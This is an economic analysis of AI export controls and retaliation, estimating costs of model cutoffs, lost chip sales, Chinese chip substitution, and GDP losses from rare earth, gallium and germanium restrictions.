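A slower pace of releases eventually costs more than a single delay, because the developer falls further behind with each release. If a new model is worth $6 billion a year more to its users than the old one, a single six-month delay costs them $3 billion in total. If the interval between models instead doubles from six months to twelve, the developer is six months behind schedule after one release and a year behind after two.

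### The value of access to models

When an export control blocks a model, users lose the difference in value between that model and the best one still available, multiplied by how much they would have used it and how long the cutoff lasts. Suppose companies in a middle power pay $100 million a month for a model that does work worth $300 million, and another model at the same price does work worth $250 million. Losing the first model costs the companies $50 million a month, although their net benefit from it was $200 million a month. A nineteen-day cutoff like the one in June 2026 would cost them about $32 million, plus the cost of switching.

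Switching can account for a large part of the cost of a short cutoff, because companies have to test the new model and rewrite software that depended on the old one. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access in June without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

The best model still available depends on how much the order covers. In June it covered two models from one company, so most users could turn to other American models. If the United States blocked all its frontier models, users would need a model it doesn't control. In July 2026 the best such model was probably Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire described it as likely the most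 capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one. Running it still costs money, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a lot of chips.

The gap also varies by task. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models at finding and exploiting software flaws. On a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, while the most capable closed models did so in about twenty on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap. A security company would still lose much more than an office that uses AI to summarise letters.

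How long the loss lasts depends on whether the control applies to one model or to every new one. The Institute for Progress put the lag between the best Chinese and American models at about 6.5 months. If the $50 million monthly gap closes steadily over that time, losing a single model costs about $160 million. If the control covers each successor, the gap never closes and the loss is $600 million a year. Building a rival frontier developer could close the gap, but at a far higher cost, which a later section estimates.

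### What the control costs the controlling country

American chipmakers lose sales when the US government restricts exports. *Decoupling Risks*, a November 2025 paper from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, models four levels of lost business in China. US chipmakers lose 10 percent of their Chinese revenue in the mildest scenario, which represents a longer Entity List, and all of it under full decoupling.

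The model starts from 2024, when US chipmakers had revenue of $318 billion worldwide, including about $77 billion from China. The assumptions are that rivals take over the lost sales in proportion to their existing market shares, and that US companies keep spending 17.7 percent of revenue on research, so research spending falls in line with sales. ITIF calls the research assumption cautious because companies usually also cut the percentage they spend on research when revenue drops.

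| Scenario | US revenue lost, first year | US revenue lost, fifth year | Research spending lost, fifth year | US share of world chip sales, fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer Entity List (10% of Chinese revenue) | $7.7 billion | $8.4 billion | $1.5 billion | 46.9% |
| 25% decoupling | $19.2 billion | $20.9 billion | $3.8 billion | 45.4% |
| 50% decoupling | $38.4 billion | $41.8 billion | $7.6 billion | 42.9% |
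| Full decoupling | $76.7 billion | $83.6 billion | $15.3 billion | 37.8% |

Without decoupling, the US share in the fifth year would be about 48 percent. In the first year of full decoupling, South Korean companies would gain the most, $20.6 billion, while Chinese companies would gain $9.1 billion. ITIF also expects the US chip industry to have more than 80,000 fewer jobs that year.

ITIF's full-decoupling scenario is a poor guide to the cost of an AI export control, because about $30 billion of its $77 billion comes from memory and analog chips, most of which have little to do with frontier AI. The two mildest scenarios are closer to actual policy. ITIF also assumes that the United States doesn't use the foreign direct product rule, although BIS relies heavily on it. The rule stops some foreign rivals from making the sales that American companies lose, which raises the cost to China without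 reducing American companies' losses.

The bigger problem is that ITIF's model counts a chip not sold to China as a lost sale. In March 2026, AI chips were scarce enough that the Institute for Progress examined whether making H200s for China would reduce the supply for American customers. If another buyer pays nearly the same price, the control costs Nvidia very little. ITIF's estimate makes more sense when chips are plentiful, or for products designed for the Chinese market.

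*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani and co-authors, studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. Its event study found that, around the announcements, the suppliers' shares did about 2.5 percent worse than market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value and the whole group $130 billion, which implies about 150 companies. Suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover.

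The $130 billion is a fall in market value, so it reflects the profits investors expect companies to lose in all future years, not just one. If profit is a quarter of lost revenue and investors discount it at 8 percent a year, a permanent loss on the scale of ITIF's Entity List scenario would reduce market value by about $24 billion, and full decoupling by about $240 billion. The New York Fed figure falls between the two, but its sample isn't limited to chipmakers, and investors may also have been pricing in further controls or Chinese retaliation. Adding the $130 billion to a separate estimate of what retaliation costs American companies may therefore count some losses twice.

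The November 2026 rule is also costing American companies sales outside China. 정 cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The day after the rule took effect, DAMAC, an Emirati company that had reportedly supplied Nvidia computing to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia. If Malaysia considered retaliating, its V would be largely lost investment like this.

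These losses give American companies a reason to lobby against the control, which weakens the government's position at home. But the losses occur with or without retaliation, so a retaliating country should count only the pressure that its own measure adds.

### Do controls speed up Chinese substitution?

V also depends on how soon China can do without American chips. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others argue that tighter controls only speed up China's progress toward self-reliance. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report with a similar conclusion.

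Some evidence supports this view. Huawei said in September 2026 that its Ascend 960DT, a chip for training models, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan. SemiAnalysis calculated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity. But each die, the central piece of silicon in a chip, still needs high-bandwidth memory, which China lacks.

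It is also hard to say how much of the substitution the controls caused. China was already trying to replace foreign chips, and ITIF's five-year figures imply that US companies' share of the Chinese market would fall from 51 percent to about 31 percent even without decoupling.

The evidence that controls still limit China's access to AI chips is stronger, at least for now. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* made generous assumptions about Huawei's production and still put its total AI computing output at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is below 4 percent. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, estimated that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Chinese companies are also willing to rent chips in Malaysia or buy smuggled ones, which suggests that they can't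 get enough good chips at home.

Changes in US policy can narrow the gap in chip performance faster than Chinese factories can. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that recent rule changes could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

More computing power doesn't produce proportionally better models. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States had about 16 times China's computing power for training AI, yet Chinese models were only 6.5 months behind. It gave distillation as one of the main reasons. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* likewise puts the lag at several months or more, while describing Chinese developers, especially startups, as short of computing power. If they can keep learning from American models, losing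 some chips sets them back less than the gap in computing power suggests. Each chip becomes more valuable if the United States also stops distillation.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) projects how many times larger the computing capacity installed in the United States would be by 2030 than the total available to Chinese companies, under a looser and a stricter US policy. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the United States restricts remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

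| China's own chip production | Looser US policy, 2030 | Stricter US policy, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

If US computing is 100 in every case, the looser policy raises Chinese companies' computing from 6 to 20 when domestic production grows slowly and from 20 to 33 when it grows quickly. The gains are nearly the same, at about 14 and 13 units, but the first more than triples the total while the second adds about two-thirds. Extra computing is worth more when computing is scarce, because developers give the first chips to their most valuable projects. The comparison covers a whole package of policies, so it overstates what China would gain from repealing the November rule alone.

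If V can quickly substitute domestic chips, its loss from the controls shrinks every year. Suppose access is worth $15 billion to V in the first year. If the controls remain equally binding, three years of access are worth $45 billion before discounting. If domestic chips reduce the annual loss by a third each year, the total is about $32 billion, and a concession that arrives only in the third year is worth less than $7 billion.

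China's government may also value access less than its AI companies do. Rhodium describes Beijing as trying to build up its own industry by forgoing American chips. If Beijing would limit purchases after a US concession, V should include only the chips it would let companies buy or rent.

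## What retaliation costs the country it is aimed at

Damage to the controlling country enters the break-even formula only through p, the probability of a concession, while an estimate for the whole world counts it as a cost. Both calculations need an estimate of the damage, and published estimates vary widely. For a Chinese cutoff of rare earths, they range from a couple of billion dollars a year to more than $1.5 trillion for the United States alone.

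Most of that spread comes from assumptions about how easily factories can do without the input, how much of the supply is cut and for how long. China's mineral controls are the clearest example because economists have studied them with methods ranging from simple addition to models of the world economy.

### Value at risk

The crudest estimates add up the output of every industry that uses the threatened input. The best-known comes from the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, which puts the production at risk outside China at $6.5 trillion a year if China fully enforced the rare earth controls it announced in October 2025. Cars make up more than $3 trillion of the total. By region, the United States and Europe each account for more than $1.5 trillion.

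This figure is far larger than the value of the trade involved. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, puts China's 2025 exports of all the products it restricts at a little over $11 billion. Nearly $600 of foreign production is therefore at risk for every dollar of restricted exports, and the ratio for rare earths alone would be higher.

The $6.5 trillion is a sales figure, so it includes the steel, glass and labour in each car, which would still be worth something if the car were never built. In *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions* (2026), Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used a narrower measure, value added at risk. An industry's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other industries, and the value added of all industries sums to GDP. They found that 34 of 405 American industries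 use rare earths. The exposed part of those industries' production had a value added of $155 billion in 2017, or 0.8 percent of GDP. The share was 2.5 percent in Germany, which has a much larger car industry, and 0.4 percent in France.

Both figures include the full value of a product if any part of it uses rare earths. In the IMF calculation, a $100,000 truck with a rare earth catalyst counts as $100,000 of exposed output. Both figures are also calculated as if factories had no stocks, other suppliers or substitutes. For these reasons, neither is a forecast of losses, although the IEA also calls its numbers "potential direct losses".

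These assumptions make value at risk overstate the loss, but it can also understate it, because it leaves out the companies that sell to the stopped factories or buy from them. The fuller IMF model described below gives a US loss of 1.5 percent of GDP, almost twice the US value added at risk, and a German loss of 1.2 percent, about half of Germany's. Value at risk is therefore useful for identifying which industries to examine, but not as an upper limit on the loss.

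### Gallium and germanium, industry by industry

A better method works out how much of the mineral would go missing and which industries would then cut production. Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, built a model of this kind for the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal earth science agency. They assumed that China stops its net exports of one or both metals to every country for a year. The calculation then has three steps:

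1. Stocks and spare production capacity outside China replace part of the lost supply.
2. Estimates of how strongly buyers and producers respond to prices give the new price and the quantity left for the rest of the world. The United States loses the same percentage of its supply as everyone else.
3. An optimisation program spreads the American shortage over about 400 industries, keeping production, sales and incomes as close as possible to their earlier levels.

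A complete gallium cutoff would reduce the rest of the world's supply by about 40 percent and raise the price more than 2.5-fold. US GDP would fall by $3.1 billion, with nearly half of the loss in the semiconductor industry. A germanium cutoff would reduce GDP by only $0.4 billion, because other countries have larger stocks of germanium and produce more of it themselves, so supply would fall by only 5.5 percent. Cutting off both metals at once would reduce GDP by $3.4 billion, slightly less than the sum of the two losses, because some of the same factories would stop in either case.

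Gallium and germanium markets are opaque, so Nassar and colleagues also ran the model with more and less favourable inputs. The loss from cutting off both metals ranged from $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. The model leaves out imported devices that foreign factories could no longer make for lack of gallium, an omission that may matter for a country that imports so many of its electronics.

China's December 2024 ban on mineral exports to the United States covered gallium and germanium. Even the highest USGS estimate of the resulting loss is less than 0.04 percent of US GDP. The ban could still hurt particular companies, and the metals' military uses may matter more to the US government than the lost GDP.

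The USGS has since extended the method. In *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals*, Nassar, Pineault and colleagues (2025) modelled more than 1,200 year-long cutoffs of 84 mineral products. They multiplied the loss from each cutoff by its probability, and the largest result was nearly $4.5 billion, for samarium, a rare earth used in heat-resistant magnets. This weighting makes sense for a government deciding which minerals to stockpile, but one deciding whether to impose a cutoff needs the unweighted loss, because it controls whether the cutoff happens. If the chance of a cutoff were 50 percent, a weighted loss of $4.5 billion would mean an unweighted loss of $9 billion.

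### Why a tiny input can stop a large industry

American makers of light trucks spent about $178 million on rare earths and magnets in 2017, or 0.09 percent of what they bought from other industries, according to Bogmans and colleagues. The IEA calculates that a tripling of rare earth prices would add 0.1 percent to the cost of a car. Carmakers would readily pay that increase, and many would pay ten times as much.

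A shortage can stop production as well as raise prices, because a motor designed around a permanent magnet doesn't run without one. In the USGS model, higher prices account for only 6 percent of the GDP loss from a gallium cutoff, and the other 94 percent comes from goods that factories can't make.

How much output falls depends on the elasticity of substitution between the mineral and everything else. Economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) used a standard formula for this. Aguilar, Darracq Pariès and colleagues, in *Global implications of export controls on rare earths*, treated the whole US economy as one producer with two inputs, rare earths and everything else. If the supply of everything else stays the same, the formula simplifies to

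Y = [a·mⁿ + (1 − a)]^(1/n), where n = (e − 1)/e

Here Y is output as a share of its normal level, m is the supply of rare earths as a share of its normal level, a is the share of rare earths in total costs, and e is the elasticity. In the ECB paper, a is 0.0003 and e is 0.10, which makes n equal to −9. If supply falls by half, m is 0.5 and mⁿ is 512. Multiplying by 0.0003 gives 0.154, and the bracket comes to 1.153. Output therefore falls by 1.6 percent, to 98.4 percent of normal, even though rare earths account for only 0.03 percent of costs.

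The table gives the loss of output for other cuts and elasticities, using the same cost share.

| Cut in rare earth supply | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 40% | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

If the elasticity of substitution is 0.8, the loss stays close to the rare earths' share of costs. If it is 0.1, a 50 percent cut in supply causes a loss about 70 times as large, and the loss rises steeply with the size of the cut. Firms can stretch their supplies to absorb a small cut, but a larger one forces them to stop production.

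The formula gives implausible results for very large cuts. With an elasticity of 0.1, it implies that an 80 percent cut would halve US output, even though hairdressers and banks would carry on much as before. A realistic model of a severe cutoff has to separate the industries that need rare earths from those that don't.

### Rare earths in the whole economy

Bogmans and colleagues modelled an economy of about 50 industries that buy from and sell to one another. They cut the supply of all rare earths and magnets by 80 percent, roughly the share that advanced economies get from China. In the first year, for which they use an elasticity of 0.015, GDP falls by 1.8 percent in Japan, 1.5 percent in the United States and 1.2 percent in Germany. Over periods of more than five years, for which they use an elasticity of 0.8, the average GDP loss across six countries is 0.006 percent.

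The United States loses more than Germany, even though Germany has far more value added at risk, because of how the car industry in each country is linked to other industries. US carmakers buy more from other industries for each car they sell than German carmakers, which rely more on their own labour and capital. The model assumes that rare earths make up the same share of an industry's bought inputs in every country, so it treats US carmakers as more dependent on rare earths. Car production falls by 9 percent in the United States and 5.8 percent in Germany, and American carmakers pass more of the loss on to their suppliers and customers.

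The ranking also depends on how GDP is measured. The figures above value each country's output in terms of imported goods, so they include changes in relative prices. Measured in real GDP, which removes price changes, the losses are 2.3 percent in Japan, 2.1 percent in Germany and 1.5 percent in the United States. The American loss is the same under both measures, but the German loss is nearly twice as large in real GDP.

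The model has three elasticities, which measure how easily producers can swap rare earths for other inputs, labour for bought inputs, and one ordinary input for another. All three are 0.015 in the low case and 0.8 in the high case. To see which mattered, Bogmans and colleagues kept the rare earth elasticity at 0.015 and raised the other two to 0.8. GDP still fell by almost as much as in the low case. The rare earth elasticity accounts for 97 percent of the difference between the two cases.

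This makes sense, because rare earths are the only thing in short supply. A car plant without magnets gains nothing from being able to replace steel with aluminium, or workers with robots. Anyone estimating the damage from a cutoff should therefore spend most of their effort finding out how fast users can replace rare earths. There is little evidence on this, as Bogmans and colleagues acknowledge. They try different values instead, and their low value is less than a sixth of the ECB's.

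A single elasticity for all rare earths also obscures how much easier they are to replace in some uses than in others. Makers of polishing powder can switch to other materials fairly easily. Some electric cars already use motors without rare earth magnets, though these are heavier or less efficient. Fighter jets and medical scanners need rare earth magnets that no substitute can match. In a shortage, firms would save the scarce material for the uses where it is worth most, which should keep the loss below what the average elasticity suggests. A government could also order them to do this.

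Two other assumptions affect the IMF model's result. The model starts from a market that is already tight, with users paying 3.5 times the normal price for rare earths, counting all the costs of securing them. It also treats the extra money that users pay during the shortage as leaving the country, so the US loss would be smaller if American traders or mining companies received some of it.

The ECB authors chose a milder cut, which they considered more plausible. In their scenario, China restricts rare earths for 18 months by about as much as its exports fell in April and May 2025. They ran it through three models. The one-producer formula gives a US loss of about 0.6 percent of output, which corresponds to a cut of about 44 percent in the table's terms. A policy brief by Aguilar, Darracq Paries and colleagues puts this model's range at 0.3 to 1.0 percent, depending on the elasticity.

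The second model adds wages, slow-moving prices and a central bank. In this model, the effective price of rare earths has to rise by nearly 500 percent for firms to halve their use. Inflation is about 0.2 percentage points higher after a year, and the central bank raises interest rates, which reduces output even in industries that use no rare earths. The third model follows the shortage through 44 industries in the United States, the euro area, China and the rest of the world. The estimated American loss ranges from 0.3 to 0.6 percent across the three models.

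For a near-total ban with almost no substitution, the third model gives 1.7 percent. The one-producer formula gives 2.3 to 3.2 percent, but it is least reliable for cuts of this size. About 2 percent seems a fair summary, close to the IMF result for an 80 percent cut.

### The estimates in dollars

The table converts these results to dollars using round figures for current GDP: $32 trillion for the United States, $5.3 trillion for Germany and $4.5 trillion for Japan. The dollar amounts are annual rates.

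| Restriction | Source | Country | Loss, share of GDP | Loss in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese gallium and germanium, one year | Nassar and colleagues | United States | 0.014% (0.007–0.04%) | $4.6 billion ($2.3–12 billion) |
| Partial cut in rare earths, 18 months | Aguilar and colleagues | United States | 0.3–0.6% | $100–190 billion |
| Near-total ban on rare earths | Aguilar and colleagues | United States | about 2% | $640 billion |
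| 80% cut in rare earths, first year | Bogmans and colleagues | United States | 1.5% | $480 billion |
| Same | Bogmans and colleagues | Japan | 1.8% | $81 billion |
| Same | Bogmans and colleagues | Germany | 1.2% | $64 billion |
| 80% cut in rare earths, after more than five years | Bogmans and colleagues | Average of six countries | 0.006% | $2 billion if applied to the United States |

The first row is larger than the original $3.4 billion because the American economy has grown since 2021, the year the USGS used.

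A rare earth cutoff costs the United States about a hundred times as much as a gallium and germanium cutoff, partly because rare earth magnets go into cars, aircraft and machinery, whereas gallium goes mostly into particular kinds of chips. The rare earth cutoff also removes a larger share of supply, 80 percent compared with about 40 percent for gallium.

But the IMF and USGS estimates also use different methods. The six costliest rare earths that ECB researchers list from the newer USGS study have probability-weighted losses totaling about $11 billion, a small fraction of the IMF figure. Bogmans and colleagues cut off all rare earths at once in the IMF estimate, while the USGS takes one mineral at a time. That difference can't fully explain the gap, because the joint loss for gallium and germanium was slightly *smaller* than the sum of the separate losses. Probability weighting accounts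 for some of the gap, and the IMF's very low elasticity probably accounts for much of the rest. The IMF result is therefore best read as a stress test, which is also how Bogmans and colleagues describe it.

Estimates of which countries are most vulnerable also differ. Japan comes first in the IMF paper, which applies the same 80 percent cut to every country. The ECB paper finds the United States more exposed than Japan, because Japan has reduced its dependence on China since the 2010 restrictions and because the paper assumes that China cuts exports most to countries it is on bad terms with. The ECB's approach seems more useful here because a retaliating country chooses its target.

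### Severity, stocks and time

How fast the loss grows with the size of the restriction depends on stocks and spare production capacity outside China. In the USGS model, blocking half of China's gallium exports costs the United States $1.5 billion and blocking all of them costs $3.1 billion, so the loss is close to proportional. For germanium, stocks outside China fully offset a restriction of up to 58 percent, so there is no loss up to that point. In the least favourable gallium case, the loss rises faster once the restriction passes about 41 percent, because producers elsewhere are then working at full capacity. Blocking half of the exports in that case costs $2.8 billion, and blocking all of them costs $8.2 billion.

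Stocks also delay the damage. The ECB authors cite estimates that Western companies hold enough rare earths for two to six months. If American users held three months' supply and China cut deliveries by 80 percent, the stocks would last nearly four months. If losses then ran at the IMF's rate of $40 billion a month, a two-month cut would cost the economy almost nothing, a six-month cut about $90 billion and a one-year cut about $330 billion. These figures assume that companies share their stocks, which they generally don't, so the first factories would close sooner.

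Larger stocks would be cheap compared with these losses. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could together hold a year's worth of their exposed magnet rare earth imports for about $200 million a year. If governments build such stocks, a cutoff would have to last more than a year to do serious damage.

The damage fades over time as users find substitutes and new suppliers. The ECB paper uses an 18-month period, chosen as long enough to run down stocks but too short for large-scale substitution. It cites an estimate that new mines, refineries and recycling plants would noticeably reduce dependence on China after two to five years, although other estimates are longer. The IMF paper covers the first year and the period after five years, but gives no estimate for the years between. That gap matters a lot in a long dispute. Over three years, an annual American loss that started at $480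 billion would total over $1.4 trillion if it stayed constant, but $630 billion if it fell by three quarters each year.

Most of the damage therefore occurs after stocks run out and before substitutes arrive. A retaliating country that wants to put pressure on the other side has to keep its measure in place at least until those stocks run out. A later section discusses whether the damage then produces a concession.

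### Tariffs

Most countries don't control the supply of a key mineral and would have to retaliate with something more ordinary, such as a tariff. ITIF's *Retaliatory Tariffs Could Cut US ITA Exports by $56 Billion* models what would happen if other countries responded in kind to the American tariffs of April 2025. It covers goods under the Information Technology Agreement, whose 82 members have agreed not to tax trade in most technology products. ITIF used 2023 import data to estimate how much less of each product foreigners would buy at the higher price.

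| US tariffs that other countries answer | Lost exports to China | Lost exports elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As announced on 2 April | $16 billion | $66 billion | $82 billion |
| After the 90-day pause, with 125% on China | $35 billion | $35 billion | $70 billion |
| After the exemption for 20 electronic products | $28 billion | $28 billion | $56 billion |

The losses equal 18 to 27 percent of US exports of these goods. ITIF expects foreign competitors to pick up many of the lost sales because they would still export to one another tariff-free.

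Lost exports can reduce GDP by less than their full value, because some of the value of an exported server comes from imported parts, and a company that loses a foreign customer may find another one, or its workers may find other jobs. If two thirds of the $56 billion is American value added and half of the workers and equipment are soon employed elsewhere, the loss of GDP is about $19 billion. Even the full $56 billion is less than 0.2 percent of US GDP. So in these models, tariffs from nearly all of America's trading partners do less damage than a partial restriction on rare earths by China alone.

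A tariff imposed in response to an AI export control would do even less harm. Only one country or bloc would impose it, so only part of the total applies. It would also do no harm where the controls already block sales, as they do for Nvidia's best chips in China. An estimate based on trade data from before the control will count these blocked sales twice, once as a cost of the control and once as a cost of retaliation.

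One advantage of tariffs as a means of pressure is that the damage starts with the first cancelled order and doesn't depend on stocks running out. It may grow over time if foreign rivals keep the customers they win.

### What happened in 2025

China's rare earth controls of spring 2025 were a partial test of these models. In May, Chinese exports of permanent magnets were about 70 percent lower than a year earlier. Companies had trouble getting even ordinary magnets that the rules didn't cover. Ford shut a factory, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift model. Yet the ECB study found that pressure on global supply chains stayed low, even in the industries that use the most rare earths. Exports soon recovered and were growing at double-digit rates again by the second half of the year.

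The models would also predict a small effect on GDP, because the worst of the shortage lasted about two months and stocks covered at least that long. The closures at a few carmakers suggest that the companies with the smallest stocks were starting to run out.

Other evidence suggests that the models overestimate the loss. Chinese customs data show that rare earth exports to the United States fell by 69 percent in April and May, but American data show imports falling by only 37 percent. Some goods may have been in transit, and others may have arrived through third countries. The ECB scenario uses the Chinese figures. If the American figures are closer to the truth, the real cut was about half as deep, and with a low elasticity the loss would be much less than half as large. In the one-producer formula, a 25 percent cut does about a fortieth of the damage of a 50 percent cut.

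Rerouting also weakened the gallium and germanium controls of 2023. American consumption of both metals hardly changed in 2023 and 2024, partly because supplies came through other countries. The USGS model excludes rerouting because it assumes that China cuts off every country. When a ban covers only one country, goods still reach it through others unless the retaliating country can police its other customers, which is presumably why China claimed authority over foreign-made goods in its October 2025 rules.

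In January 2026 China restricted exports of dual-use goods, including some rare earths, to Japan. The restrictions again caused a few price spikes and brief stoppages at large carmakers, but stocks and other suppliers made up much of the shortage.

Prices have stayed high since the shortages ended. In the spring of 2026, gallium and two of the main heavy rare earths cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium cost almost three times as much, according to the IEA. The expense is small for most users, but the higher prices give suppliers outside China a reason to expand.

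A restriction of two or three months would probably cost the American economy as a whole close to nothing, though a few manufacturers would suffer serious losses. The ECB's figure of 0.3 to 0.6 percent is plausible only if China maintains a deep cut, and stops most of the shipments that evade it, after its customers' stocks have run out. In 2025, China began issuing licences before those stocks ran out.

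## What retaliation costs the country that imposes it

A retaliating country often starts paying for its measure before the other side feels much. If China halted rare earth exports tomorrow, Chinese exporters would lose sales at once, while foreign factories could run on their stocks for months. The costs usually arrive in this order:

1. Exporters lose sales as soon as the government blocks shipments.
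2. Importers pay more from the first delivery after a tariff takes effect.
3. Companies that need parts, software or licences from the controlling country cut production if those supplies stop.
4. Over the following months, companies cancel or move investments that depended on open trade.
5. Over several years, buyers find substitutes and the chokepoint loses its value.

Lost sales and more expensive imports mostly end when the country lifts the measure, so they belong largely in C, the running cost in the break-even formula. Lost leverage is harder to recover, because buyers who have redesigned a product or opened a mine rarely return to their old supplier, even if the dispute ends in a concession. Much of that loss therefore belongs in K, the cost the country bears whatever the other side does, although the financial loss comes years later.

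### The early gain from export restrictions

A country that produces most of the world's supply of a mineral can gain from selling less of it, because the price rises. Suppose it exports $1 billion a year at a production cost of $600 million, for a profit of $400 million. If it halves its exports and the price triples, sales rise to $1.5 billion, costs fall to $300 million, and profit rises to $1.2 billion. The European Central Bank's study of rare earth controls also found that China gains in the short run.

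The gain shrinks as buyers learn to use less. If the price falls back to 20 percent above its old level while exports stay at half, sales are worth $600 million and the profit is $300 million, less than before the restriction.

The form of the restriction determines who receives the early gain. An export tax gives the money to the government, and a licensing system leaves it with the exporters that get licences. A complete ban brings in nothing and loses the whole $400 million profit. A ban on sales to one country costs less, because exporters can sell to others, but it is easier to evade.

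### How industry responded to China's 2010 restrictions

In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) studied how buyers adapted the last time China cut off rare earths. In July 2010, China reduced its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent. In September, China halted shipments to Japan after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats in disputed waters. World prices rose 10-fold to 45-fold, depending on the element. The United States, the EU, Japan and Canada took the case to the World Trade Organization and won in 2014, and China dropped its quotas in 2015.

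The study first measured how much each manufacturing industry depends on rare earths. Alfaro and colleagues added data on five rare earths to a table of what 405 groups of American industries buy from one another. They multiplied each industry's need for an element, including the amount in the parts it buys, by a score from 0 to 100 for how hard that element is to replace. Makers of motors with dysprosium magnets score high because nothing else works as well. Rare earths in nickel-metal hydride batteries count for less because lithium-ion batteries can replace those batteries.

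The measure of innovation uses about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths. The language model GPT-4 matched each patent to an industry and identified those that help companies use rare earths more efficiently or replace them. The export data come from United Nations trade records for the 50 largest economies from 2002 to 2018.

The main test compares industries within the same country or region, before and after 2010. Before the restrictions, patents and exports had followed similar trends in industries that depended more on rare earths and those that depended less, so a gap that opened afterwards probably came from the restrictions. Electric cars and wind turbines, which use a lot of magnets, were growing anyway, and that growth could also have caused the gap. To account for this, Alfaro and colleagues adjusted for each industry's total patents, its subsidies and the growth of its export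 markets. They also compared each industry with the same industry in China, where green technology was also booming but rare earths stayed plentiful. The gap remained after these checks. The surge in patents also faded after 2015, which fits a temporary shortage better than a lasting shift to green technology.

Outside China, industries that were one standard deviation more sensitive to the rare-earth shortage produced 7.4 percent more of these patents after 2010, while there was no clear change in China. The more sensitive industries' exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster relative to other industries, or about 3 percent over eight years. The effect on exports was largest in Japan, smaller in Europe and too uncertain in the United States to distinguish from zero. The export growth came mainly from larger quantities, so it wasn't just manufacturers raising prices to cover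 the cost of rare earths.

The industries that China's restrictions should have hurt most therefore did better than the industries they were compared with. That doesn't prove the restrictions increased foreign exports overall, because this kind of comparison can't reveal a loss that all the industries shared.

### What China gained and how long it lasted

To estimate the overall effect, Alfaro and colleagues built a model of the world economy with five regions and 14 industries. In the model, China is the only supplier of rare earths, and its export tax makes them three times as expensive abroad as at home, based on the average gap between export and domestic prices from 2010 to 2012.

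The model has two versions, one in which companies keep their existing technology and one in which research moves to wherever it has become more profitable. If an industry can't easily replace rare earths, a shortage increases its spending on them, and inventions that reduce their use become more valuable. The estimated elasticity of substitution between rare earths and labour is 0.77 in transport equipment, low enough for this to happen. It is 1.39 in textiles, where research moves away from such inventions.

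| Change in consumption after the export tax | Technology stays fixed | Technology adapts |
|---|---|---|
| China | +0.120% | +0.030% |
| Europe | −0.076% | −0.021% |
| Japan | −0.047% | −0.012% |
| United States | −0.039% | −0.009% |

Adaptation cuts China's gain by three quarters, from $12 billion to $3 billion a year for every $10 trillion of Chinese consumption. The damage abroad shrinks by about as much, so China loses most of its leverage as well as most of its extra income.

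In the model, China also does better by restricting exports than by cutting production. A 20 percent cut in world supply, without an export tax, makes China worse off along with everyone else. Chinese manufacturers also pay the higher price, and world demand falls so much that China earns less from its rare earths.

An export tax keeps the mineral cheap at home, which helps domestic manufacturers but can also support weak companies. Alfaro and colleagues cite a study of Indonesia's nickel export restrictions by Kee and Xie, who found that lower domestic prices let smaller, less efficient companies enter the industries that use nickel.

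The size of China's early gain is uncertain. The elasticities in this model are far higher than the 0.1 the European Central Bank used, partly because they cover whole industries, including many products without rare earths. With a lower elasticity, foreign buyers would cut their purchases less at first, and China's early gain would be larger. Alfaro and colleagues set the strength of the research response to match the patent data, so it is more an input to the model than a finding.

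The model has no mines outside China, so it leaves out the possibility that using export restrictions will lead to new supply elsewhere and weaken China's leverage without ending it. China mined 98 percent of the world's rare earths in 2009 and mines about 60 percent now. The new supply took years to arrive. A processing plant in Malaysia started production in 2013, while the Mountain Pass mine in California reopened, went bankrupt and resumed work only in 2018. China still does about 90 percent of the processing, which is why its restrictions could stop car factories again in 2025.

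### Withholding ASML's machines

A country that retaliates by withholding equipment usually loses the sale and often the service contract, whereas China had a mineral it could sell for more. The EU's strongest option for this kind of retaliation would be to withhold lithography equipment made by the Dutch company ASML.

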